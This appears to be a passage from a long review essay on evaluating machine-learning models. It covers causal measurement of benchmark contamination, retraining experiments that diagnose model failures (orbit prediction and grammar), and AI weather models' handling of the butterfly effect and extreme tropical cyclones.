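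Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences, and it relies on an assumption called parallel trends. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) applies the method over the course of training, under the assumption that a model's performance on different batches of text would have changed similarly if it had not trained on them.

### How the equal-drop assumption fails

The same edit may affect seen and unseen items differently for reasons other than exposure. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that easy items tend to be short and formulaic, which makes them more likely to recur online. If the edit in the example would have lowered scores on the seen items by only 2 points without exposure, the true effect of exposure is 12 points instead of 8. If it would have lowered them by 14, exposure had no effect. Edits can lower scores this much without exposure. Xiao and Cheng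 found that paraphrasing HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short texts, lowered the scores of uncontaminated models by about 21 points. Matching the two groups on difficulty helps, provided the tester measures difficulty with models that haven't seen the items.

Memorizing a test item can also help a model answer an edited version of it. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained four models on the public wording of 100 test items, repeating this with four random seeds. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen, both relative to items that had not been leaked. Comparing the original wording with a paraphrase would therefore reveal only about 6 points of the effect. Opoku and Banahene estimate that 76% of the effect stays hidden, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. Changing the numbers in the items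 as well as the wording should reveal more of the effect.

If the model trained on a paraphrase instead of the original, the difference between its scores on the two can even have the wrong sign. In the experiments that Xiao and Cheng analysed, models trained on paraphrased test items appeared to do 9 points worse on the originals than on the paraphrases, after adjustment for an uncontaminated model.

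Finally, exposure to some items can improve performance on others. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, using solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.3% on the unseen half and reached 87.9% on the seen half. Comparing the two halves after training would suggest an effect of only 0.6 points, even though training raised accuracy on the unseen half by about 21 points.

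The researchers then used a more realistic dose, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworded MuSR puzzles. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than models trained without the puzzles. The researchers call this shallow generalisation because in most cases the gains did not extend to a related benchmark. However, Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that benchmark, which made the benchmark a poor test of wider improvement.

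Opoku and Banahene saw a similar spread when they leaked a random half of 120 arithmetic items into the training data of two small models, with ten training runs per condition. Compared with training on other arithmetic, the leak increased the models' advantage on the original wording over rewrites by 2.0 points in one model (95% interval 0.6 to 3.4) and 4.3 points in the other (−1.8 to 10.4). The advantage was about as large on the items they had not leaked.

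### Tasks with invented rules

A tester who invents a rule knows that the exact task was not in the training data. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages in a prompt, gave no examples, and asked models to write in them. They chose rules that a model would often break if it followed familiar word patterns. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, running Qwen both with and without written reasoning, and collected 50 outputs per model for each rule.

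In these initial results, each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Simple recall can't explain this. But the models may have practised on other invented languages, a kind of exposure to similar items that *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls distributional.

Testing a model on invented rules also doesn't show how much exposure raised its score on an existing benchmark. The new task may be harder for other reasons, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure the effect of exposure alone. And once the tester publishes the rules, later models can train on them. A program that generates new rules on demand, like the one behind ReplaySCM, avoids this second problem.

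### Deciding at random what goes into training

If test items enter the training data at random, seen and unseen items are equally difficult on average. Without exposure, an edit would also lower both groups' scores by the same amount on average, so the tester no longer has to assume this.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built pairs of models to measure the effect of training exposure. Both models in a pair learned from the same web text, but the researchers also added test items to one model's data, randomly choosing whether each item appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). All the inserted material, which also included book passages and biographies, made up 0.08% of the smaller dataset.

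With that dataset, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. A given number of copies had less effect in the larger dataset, and the larger models memorised more. By the end of training, models had forgotten copies inserted only in the first quarter, but had memorised copies inserted in the last quarter more strongly than copies spread throughout. The number of copies alone therefore doesn't predict how much they inflate a score.

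The tester can also check whether exposure to some items helps with others by comparing both models in a pair on items that neither saw. Wei, Godbole and colleagues found only small gains of this kind, and on one benchmark performance fell. Spiesberger and colleagues found much larger gains, possibly because they added the puzzles late in training and included worked solutions.

Training a separate model for every question would be expensive. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in one training run on 210 billion tokens, with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, four copies of a test item inflated accuracy by about one percentage point, and 144 copies inflated it by 19 points. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the training data, and when Bordt and Pawelczyk checked for interference between experiments,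 they found it was negligible.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied problems that require a written solution rather than a multiple-choice answer. They trained separate models of 34 to 344 million parameters on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 problems. Scores barely changed with ten copies or fewer, then jumped at around 100. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training data.

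The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers. But uncontaminated models solved almost none of the problems, so the experiment can't show what exposure does for a model with some mathematical skill. Opoku and Banahene used more capable models, which may be why so much of the gain carried over to paraphrases in their experiment.

Training on more fresh text weakened the advantage from memorisation. Further training on MATH's separate practice problems made the test solutions easier to predict for models that had seen fewer than ten copies, but harder for those that had seen more, apparently because these models forgot some of what they had memorised. Adding randomness to the models' word choices reduced the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about two for lightly contaminated models.

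### Correcting a score by spiking the data

Developers could deliberately contaminate training data to correct an inflated score as well as to study it. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers insert some test items into the training data at known rates. Observing how the model responds to these items helps the developer estimate whether the model has seen others.

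For each item, let y be 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. Let m be the estimated probability that the item was in the training data, and c the estimated probability that the model would have answered correctly without having seen it. The corrected score is the average over all items of

m × c + (1 − m) × y.

For example, a correct answer with m = 0.9 and c = 0.4 counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 instead of 1. The researchers estimate m from how predictable the item's text is to the model, calibrated on the spiked items. They estimate c from another language model's confidence in the correct answer, calibrated on items known to be clean. A simpler correction weights each item by 1 − m, which nearly removes items the model has probably seen.

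They tested both corrections on the pair of Hubble models with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. They used half of the items, about 4,000, for calibration and drew simulated tests of 500 items, 30% of them contaminated, from the rest. The uncontaminated model's score on each test served as the correct score. The table gives the typical error on MMLU, in percentage points, over 1,000 simulations.

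| Contaminated items | No correction | Weighting by 1 − m | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The full correction works well when contamination is heavy and random. It makes the score less accurate when only easy items leaked, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway, and it leaves a large error when hard items leaked. Accidental leaks are not a random sample of test items, so developers would need some idea of which items were likely to leak before trusting the corrected score.

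Calibrating the simpler correction takes as few as ten spiked items. Calibrating it on Wikipedia passages reduced the error on MMLU under heavy random contamination from 13.1 to 5.5 points. A developer could therefore spike the data with general text and later correct scores on benchmarks that don't exist yet.

The contamination in these simulations was all exact copies. Paraphrases might be harder to detect. The method is also not designed to remove gains that spread to unseen items. Wei, Li and colleagues regard those gains as genuine generalisation, but a tester who wants to know whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems may not.

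### When the problem is too little exposure

A model can look less capable than its architecture allows if it didn't see relevant examples in training. Renduchintala and Bhatia studied this in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) using BLiMP, which tests 67 grammatical constructions with pairs of sentences. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. For example, "It is herself that Maria blamed" is grammatical and "It is herself that blamed Maria" is not.

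The researchers trained GPT-2 Small, a network with 124 million parameters, on 100 million tokens of web text and picked the nine constructions on which it scored below 50%. For each one, they trained a new model after replacing 1% of the text with synthetic documents containing about 3,000 examples of that construction. As a control, they trained another model with 1% synthetic text that targeted no construction.

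| Construction | Web text only | With untargeted text | With targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ever" in sentences with "only" | 20.9 | 17.0 | 69.4 |
| "Each" after "there is" | 23.4 | 12.6 | 51.8 |
| "Who" or "that" before a distant gap | 23.8 | 24.6 | 41.2 |
| "Ever" in questions | 30.8 | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| "It is herself that Maria blamed" | 37.2 | 44.7 | 78.9 |
| Questions about part of a clause used as subject | 40.4 | 31.3 | 52.2 |
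| Splitting phrases such as "what snake" | 45.3 | 44.6 | 63.2 |
| Splitting such phrases in joined clauses | 46.5 | 40.7 | 62.4 |
| "Herself" or "themselves" with a misleading noun nearby | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.0 |

Eight constructions improved by 12 to 49 points, although two of them stayed below 50% and two ended just above it. The architecture and the amount of training were the same throughout, and untargeted text did not produce these gains. The earlier failures therefore came mostly from missing exposure rather than a limit of the architecture. For the construction with Maria, a dose of 0.01%, or about 30 examples, raised accuracy from 37.2% to 72.3%. Llama-3 70B, a far larger model trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scores 49.6% on the same construction.

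The researchers generated the synthetic documents with another language model, GPT-OSS 120B, which they instructed to follow the sentence pattern of each test. The trained models may therefore have learned that pattern without the broader rule. Targeting one construction often improved performance on related ones, which suggests that some of the learning was more general, but it worsened performance on others.

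The ninth construction requires a model to connect a word such as "themselves" to the right noun. In "The sisters who admired Tom blamed themselves", Tom is closer to the verb, but "themselves" refers to the sisters. Smaller doses did not help either, giving 46.1% at 0.01% and 49.6% at 0.1%. Renduchintala and Bhatia suspect that the distance and the misleading noun make this construction hard, and that it may need many more examples.

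It also differs from most of the others because the original model was close to guessing rather than consistently wrong. BLiMP has 1,000 pairs per construction, so guessing would usually give an accuracy between 47% and 53%. The model may lack the capacity to learn the rule, or the added text may have contained too little evidence for it. Testing larger doses and larger networks would help separate these explanations.

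### What outsiders can do

Only someone who controls training can randomize what goes into it. Developers can do this for their own models, and university researchers can do it with small ones, as most of these experiments show. Results from small models can't be used directly to correct for exposure in a commercial one, because the effect depends on model size, the amount of other data and when the copies appear during training.

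An outsider can still compare a model's scores on the parts of a benchmark it probably saw in training with its scores on the parts it probably didn't. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, examined AfriXNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Of its 1,050 English items, 1,047 appear word for word in an older test, XNLI. One model, whose documentation says it trained on XNLI's development items, scored 100% on those items and 89% on the rest in English, and 99% and 74% in Swahili. Another model scored at least 97% on both parts in English, French and Swahili but averaged 52% across 15 other African languages, which suggests that it had seen both parts. The items in those 15 languages are translations of the same originals, so a word-for-word search would not detect any advantage from having seen the English versions.

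The audit by Opoku and Banahene requires only a record of which answers were right. An outside auditor rewrites each public item twice, keeping the facts and answer the same and the rewrites private, then compares scores on the original and rewritten versions. Items that were never public are rewritten in the same way to measure how much rewording alone changes the score. Opoku and Banahene tested five open models on two benchmarks, and none of the ten combinations showed an advantage for the public wording that pointed to exposure. In four of the ten, the interval ruled out an advantage of more than about five points. These limits apply only to the advantage of the original wording, so contamination could have a much larger effect that the audit doesn't detect.

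If a developer reveals the probabilities its model assigns to text, an outsider can also check whether the model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's items in their published order than in a shuffled order. Oren and colleagues proposed this test in 2024. A positive result is strong evidence that the model trained on the benchmark, but it doesn't measure how much that training raised the model's score. For outsiders to estimate the increase, developers would need to deliberately add some benchmark items to their training data and publish a list of them.

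## Retraining with one factor changed to find the cause of a failure

A failed intervention test shows that a model is wrong but not why, and each possible cause needs a different repair. The architecture may be unable to represent the right structure. The training set-up, such as the way the developer encodes the inputs, may have led the network to learn a different structure. Or the data may lack the evidence that would favour the right one.

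To find the cause of a failure, the tester can change one factor in the training, train the model again, and repeat the test it failed. If the new model passes while a copy retrained without the change still fails, the changed factor contributed to the failure. Each version needs several training runs, because results also vary with the random seed. The grammar experiment in the previous section followed this pattern by adding missing constructions to the training text. The comparison of taxi networks did not, because the networks differed in more than the type of route they trained on.

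Two problems can spoil such an experiment. Changing one factor often changes another. For example, deleting some of the data also makes the dataset smaller. Some changes also have an effect only in combination, so a factor may matter even if changing it alone makes no difference. Both problems came up in work on planetary orbits and weather.

### An orbit model without the law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses around the sun, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to many other problems. The force between a sun of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at distance r is

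F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict positions also learns Newton's mechanics.

They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of 10 million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. On solar systems it had never seen, the network predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. It did much better than two simple baselines, one that repeated the planet's last position and one that gave the average position for its orbit.

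To find out what the network had learned, the researchers used a test they call an inductive bias probe. A small set of examples usually fits many different rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some of these rules over others. A network that has learned Newton's mechanics should favour rules that depend on Newton's variables: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The probe works as follows:

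1. Choose the variables that make up the state in the world model under test.
2. Create many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune the network on each task separately, which means training it a little further on that task's examples.
4. Compare its answers on new inputs. Two inputs with the same state should always get the same answer, while two with different states should get different answers in many of the tasks.

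For example, suppose a walker starts at the first of five positions on a line. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to the second position. Each task randomly labels every position 0 or 1. If a network learns that "right" has the label 1, it should also give 1 to "right, right, left". If it often gives the two sequences different labels, it isn't basing its answers on the walker's position.

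For orbits, the researchers created 100 tasks whose answers were linear functions of Newton's variables. They compared the transformer with an oracle, a simple model that received the true values of those variables. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on a planet. Its predictions were poor even for our solar system, where it trained on 1% of the true forces. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to relate its predictions to the true masses and distances. They did this for five random samples of solar systems.

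| Sample | Formula recovered for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Symbolic regression returns some formula for almost any numbers, so the individual formulas mean little. The important evidence is that the formulas all differ, and that the same method recovered the true law from the oracle's predictions in every sample.

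The oracle had an advantage, though, because it received the planet's mass directly, and the force depends on that mass. An orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, since gravity accelerates light and heavy planets equally. The transformer could at best have inferred the mass from the slight motion of the sun, and even Jupiter moves our sun by only about a third of the width of a bin. This may explain part of the failure across many solar systems. It is a weaker explanation within a single solar system, where each planet's mass is fixed and can be inferred from the training forces.

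### The same probe on other networks

Vafa and colleagues also used the probe to compare architectures trained on the same data, and trained networks with untrained ones. The table gives results for a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. The "same" score is higher when a network gives matching answers for inputs with the same state, and the "different" score is higher when it gives different answers for inputs with different states.

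| Network | Line, same | Line, different | Othello, same | Othello, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On the line of five positions, the trained LSTM did much better than the trained transformer, so the architecture mattered. In Othello, training to predict the next move left the transformer's first score unchanged and lowered its second. The researchers found that networks tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. Predicting a legal next move doesn't require telling such boards apart, so the training objective probably contributed to this failure.

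### Tokens, noise and the length of the context

The orbit experiment did not show why the transformer had failed to learn Newton's mechanics. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause in the training set-up.

They first examined how the network represented positions. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which starts out random, so before training the embeddings of two neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of two bins at opposite ends of the solar system. In the network released by Vafa and colleagues, the best linear formula for recovering a bin's position from its embedding had an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this inaccurately can't calculate distances accurately, and the law of gravity depends on distance.

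Liu and colleagues then trained small networks on simple waves, varying the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D. The unexplained share of the variation in position was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins multiplies this share by about 2.5, while doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. A finer grid therefore gives a worse map unless the data grows faster than the number of bins.

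The network can instead be given the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found a likely reason. When the network's predictions become its next inputs, small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the inputs during training made the network much more tolerant of these errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers beat bins at every dataset size, but without noise, bins could do better when there was plenty of data. A tester who changed only the input format could therefore have wrongly concluded that the bins were not part of the problem.

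Even with both changes, the network did not learn Newton's mechanics. The remaining factor was the context, the number of past positions the network can use. If the time step Δt is short, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. The last two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one. But a network that can use 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

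Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to check which quantities they could read from the activations.

| Context | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks with longer contexts made better predictions on undisturbed orbits. Liu and colleagues attribute this to fitting an ellipse, since a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. Giving the planet a sudden push halfway through its orbit should distinguish the two approaches. A network that uses only the last two positions could adjust almost immediately, but one that fits an ellipse to the whole history would be combining points from two different orbits.

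This is good evidence that context length affects what a network represents, but weaker evidence that Liu and colleagues have repaired the original failure. They simplified the problem to a single planet around a fixed sun of constant mass, with one time interval between positions instead of two. Vafa and colleagues also tested their network by fine-tuning it on new tasks, while Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, which can show that the information is present but not that the network would use it.

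The probe may also make the result look stronger than it is. The equation above can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a linear combination of three successive positions. A network that stores its two inputs and an accurate prediction may therefore already contain the horizontal and vertical parts of the force in a form that a linear probe can read. The strength of the force is better evidence because it isn't a linear combination of positions. Fine-tuning the short-context network on forces, as in the original experiment, would directly test whether it yields the same law in every sample.

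### Four physical tests that a weather model passed

The question about the orbit model also applies to AI weather models, and it matters more there because forecasting centres now use some of them. These models learn from past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then use each prediction as the input for the next. Pangu-Weather was one of the first to rival physics-based forecasts. It learned from 39 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. It has four separate networks, one each for predicting 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead.

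Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested whether Pangu had learned realistic physics. They started from the average weather of a season, which is smoother than the weather on any real day, and added local disturbances. If x̄ is the average state and N(x) is the network's prediction from state x, they calculated each step as

next state = N(x) − [N(x̄) − x̄].

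The correction in brackets keeps the average state constant when there is no disturbance, so any change must come from the disturbance. One experiment also added a little heat at every step.

- Steady heating in the tropics produced waves that spread into higher latitudes over about 20 days.
- A disturbance in the winter jet stream over the North Pacific developed into realistic storms and fronts.
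- In an area of low pressure with no wind, air began to flow inwards. It then turned until, after about six hours, it was blowing around the low, as the earth's rotation requires.
- A weak low over the tropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane only if it was at least about 5 hectopascals deep, and it decayed if the researchers removed all moisture from the air.

Hakim and Masanam found that local disturbances spread in physically plausible ways. They had expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevented this.

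The researchers compared these results with known patterns but did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. Pangu's training data also included many real storms and hurricanes, though none that started from such a smooth average state. Its success is evidence that it can apply what it learned about storms to unfamiliar starting conditions, but does not show how it responds to much smaller disturbances.

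### Tiny disturbances and the butterfly effect

People often use "the butterfly effect" to mean that small causes can have large consequences. Meteorologists also use it for a stronger claim, that there is a fixed limit to how far ahead anyone can predict the weather.

If errors in the starting state doubled every day, whatever their size, halving the initial error would add a day of useful forecasts, and cutting it to a thousandth would add about ten days. Reducing the error further could extend forecasts without limit. In the real atmosphere, very small errors grow much faster than this, mainly in storm clouds, and then spread to larger weather systems.

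Suppose an error takes six days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest ones, three days to reach the medium-sized systems from smaller ones, one and a half days for the step before that, and so on. The total, 6 + 3 + 1.5 + …, never exceeds 12 days, however small the original error. Estimates of this limit for the real atmosphere are about two weeks.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, compared the AI model Pangu with ICON, a conventional physics-based model. They ran each model from five slightly different starting states and measured how far the forecast winds diverged. When the initial differences matched the uncertainty in current forecasts, the spread grew at a similar rate in both models. This served as a control, showing that Pangu responds fairly realistically to errors of this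 size.

They then reduced the initial differences to a thousandth of that size. The spread grew enormously within hours in ICON but only tripled in three days in Pangu, leaving Pangu's spread about 100,000 times too small. Someone who looked only at Pangu could conclude that better observations would extend weather forecasts indefinitely.

Three years later, Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested six AI models for six signs of the butterfly effect, including fast initial growth, growth concentrated where it rains, and a limit to predictability. No model showed all six in a physically consistent way. Pangu and the much larger Aurora showed none.

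Two other models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, seemed to pass parts of the test, but the rapid growth of tiny disturbances disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on CPUs instead of GPUs. AI models usually calculate with fewer digits on GPUs, and the rounding errors can be larger than the disturbances being tested. The apparent butterfly effect was therefore numerical noise. Changing the hardware required no retraining, so it is worth trying before experiments that do.

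Selz and Craig suggest that the training data are the main cause. ERA5 and similar datasets only estimate the true state of the atmosphere, with errors about a thousand times larger than the disturbances in the test. Most of the models were also trained with an objective that rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes, which does little to make them give different forecasts for two nearly identical starting states.

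The six models differ in architecture and size but were all trained on this kind of data, which makes the explanation plausible. However, they also have other things in common, such as learning to predict only a short time ahead. Isolating the cause required training networks that differed only in their data.

### Twelve networks in a toy atmosphere

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, did this with Lorenz 96, a set of equations that behaves like a very simple atmosphere. Eight slow variables represent large-scale weather, and each is linked to 32 fast ones that represent small-scale processes. Because the researchers generated the data from the equations, they could choose how much of the system to give each network.

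They made six versions of the data. Three contained only the slow variables, and three contained all the variables. Each group had one version recorded at every step of the simulation, one at every fifth step and one at every tenth. For each version, they trained one network to predict the future and another to predict the past. All twelve networks had the same architecture and training objective.

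| | Slow variables, every tenth step | All variables, every step |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of tiny disturbances | slow, at the same rate whatever their size | very fast, and faster for smaller ones |
| Forecasts of the slow variables | good | about seven times worse |
| Predictions of the past | useful, but worse than forecasts | quickly blow up |

The behaviour in the last column resembles that of the equations. Results for the other versions of the data followed the same trend. Networks that saw only the slow variables still largely lacked the effect even when every step was recorded, so recording every step was not enough on its own.

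Architecture and training objective can't explain the differences between the networks, since neither changed. The result also counts against the idea that AI models miss the butterfly effect mainly because their objective favours averages. Small differences grew rapidly in networks with such an objective when they were trained on the complete data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks on output from PlaSim, a simplified climate model. These data contained no errors from estimating the real atmosphere, yet the networks still missed the effect, so such errors are not needed to produce the failure. The remaining explanation is that the data leave out small and fast processes.

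Omitting the fast variables can also improve forecasts. A network trained only on the slow variables can learn the average influence of the fast ones without tracking each one, so errors in the fast variables can't spread to its forecasts. In the network trained on only the slow variables at every tenth step, errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the full system.

Predicting the past is a useful extra test because an accurate model should fail it. Processes such as friction smooth out small differences. Running the equations backwards makes those differences grow so fast that even a tiny error ruins the result. Yet a network trained on ERA5 gave useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. This shows that the network learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

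### Shorter steps and worse forecasts

Pangu's four networks allow a similar comparison without retraining. They have different time steps, but their developers trained them all on ERA5 at the same resolution and with the same kind of objective. Users normally run the 24-hour network as much as possible and use the others only for the hours in between. Hassanzadeh and colleagues instead ran each network on its own.

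Tiny disturbances grew faster as the time step became shorter. With the 1-hour network, their growth came close to ICON's, starting at the smallest scales and spreading to larger ones. Forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network but only 2.0 days with the 1-hour network. The researchers counted a forecast as useful while its departures from normal conditions had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the observed departures.

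Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the 1-hour network shows the real butterfly effect. ERA5 still leaves out many small processes, and the forecasts did not always diverge fastest where it rained. At the smallest scales, the spread between forecasts eventually became larger than is physically possible.

Changing the time step also changes how many times the network runs. A nine-day forecast takes nine steps with the 24-hour network and 216 with the 1-hour network, and every step can add an error. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from these added errors rather than from more realistic physics. The toy atmosphere avoids this problem because networks with the same time step take the same number of steps. There, adding the fast variables still made tiny disturbances grow much faster.

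### Is the missing effect a defect?

The missing butterfly effect is a structural failure, because a network trained on data that lacks the fast processes cannot represent them, however well its developers estimate its parameters. Hassanzadeh and colleagues consider the missing effect a feature in a model meant to predict large-scale weather several days ahead, but a bug in one meant to represent the physics of the atmosphere. Many physics-based models also deliberately omit sound waves, which take a lot of computation and barely affect the weather. But small, fast processes such as those in storm clouds affect weather and climate much more than sound waves do.

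Selz and Craig see no sign so far that the omission harms everyday forecasts. Errors in the starting conditions of current forecasts are so large that ordinary error growth dominates, and AI models reproduce that growth fairly well. By their estimate, the butterfly effect would dominate only if those errors fell to about 10% of their present size. They note that it might already matter in rare situations, such as severe thunderstorms over North America.

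Omitting the butterfly effect would be serious for a weather service deciding how much to spend on better observations. In an AI model without the effect, each halving of the starting error would add about another day of useful forecasts, without limit. In Selz and Craig's experiments with ICON, the benefit levelled off at about 12 to 13 days. The omission could also matter for AI models that simulate the climate over long periods, since developers often train them on even less detailed data.

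It isn't clear whether a model can have both accurate forecasts and realistic error growth. Adding physics or more training data has not been enough so far. NeuralGCM calculates large-scale air movements from physical equations, and Aurora was trained on a wide range of weather and climate data, but neither reproduces realistic error growth. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest representing the missing processes through random variation and a memory of earlier states, but they have not yet tested this.

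Newer models still have related problems. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (September 2026), Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues examined four models that produce many possible forecasts from each starting state: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and an ensemble version of NeuralGCM. In all four, uncertainty spread from smaller to larger scales, as it should. The three models without built-in physics made skilful forecasts but did not move energy between scales realistically.

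Chen and colleagues also conclude that the models poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. The evidence comes mostly from NeuralGCM. At the small scale they examined, the other three models started with about as much spread as the physics-based forecasts had once their spread stopped growing, so they had little room to show rapid growth. Testing them properly would require much smaller initial differences, like those in Selz and Craig's experiments.

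### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

Retraining can also show what an ability depends on, by removing something from the training data and checking whether the ability disappears. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet. A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but so rare that it doesn't appear in the historical record. Testing a model on storms that have never happened is hard, so the researchers left real storms out of the training data and used those as substitutes.

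Sun and colleagues trained versions of the model on weather data from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data and another without the periods that had tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-step scale. For other versions, they removed these storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

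All versions forecast global weather about equally well, so the smaller amount of training data had not made the models worse in general, and an ordinary accuracy score would not have distinguished them. But the version trained without major cyclones could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms, which suggests that it could not extrapolate from weaker ones. The versions whose training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin did show some skill in that basin, apparently by transferring what they had learned from storms elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026) studies the same kind of transfer for the record rainfall in Dubai in 2024.

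This result affects how we should interpret Pangu's success in producing hurricanes from a weak low. Pangu's training data included real hurricanes, and the experiment did not require it to produce one stronger than any of those. Sun and colleagues have released the weights of 25 trained models and the lists of removed dates, so others can test the same models on different storms.

More recent models forecast cyclones much better. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (October 2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues compared three of them with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 178 cyclones. The strongest, Google DeepMind's FGN, forecast a storm's location better than the ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that the researchers could compare. An operational version of GenCast did so for 78%.

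FGN and GenCast both still made the strongest winds too weak, but they preserved an important part of a storm's structure, the tendency for stronger winds to accompany lower pressure. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data.

The training data are an obvious possible cause, because ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. Developers had fine-tuned both models on more recent data with stronger winds, yet the models' storms still resembled those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues think the original training may still be influencing the models. Their comparison can't establish this, because they did not retrain the models and they tested the earlier versions on different storms.

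Low resolution is another possible cause, because a coarse grid blurs the small area where a cyclone's winds are strongest. However, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) provides evidence that a coarse grid doesn't prevent accurate intensity forecasts. Its model, WeatherNext Cyclones, has a coarser input grid than other global models, yet it predicts storm intensity better than specialised regional models with far finer grids. WeatherNext Cyclones learned from a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data. To measure how much the database contributed, the model's developers would have to train the same model without it.

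None of these newer evaluations removed strong storms from the training data. They show that AI models have become better at forecasting cyclones, but not whether the models can now forecast a storm stronger than any they were trained on.
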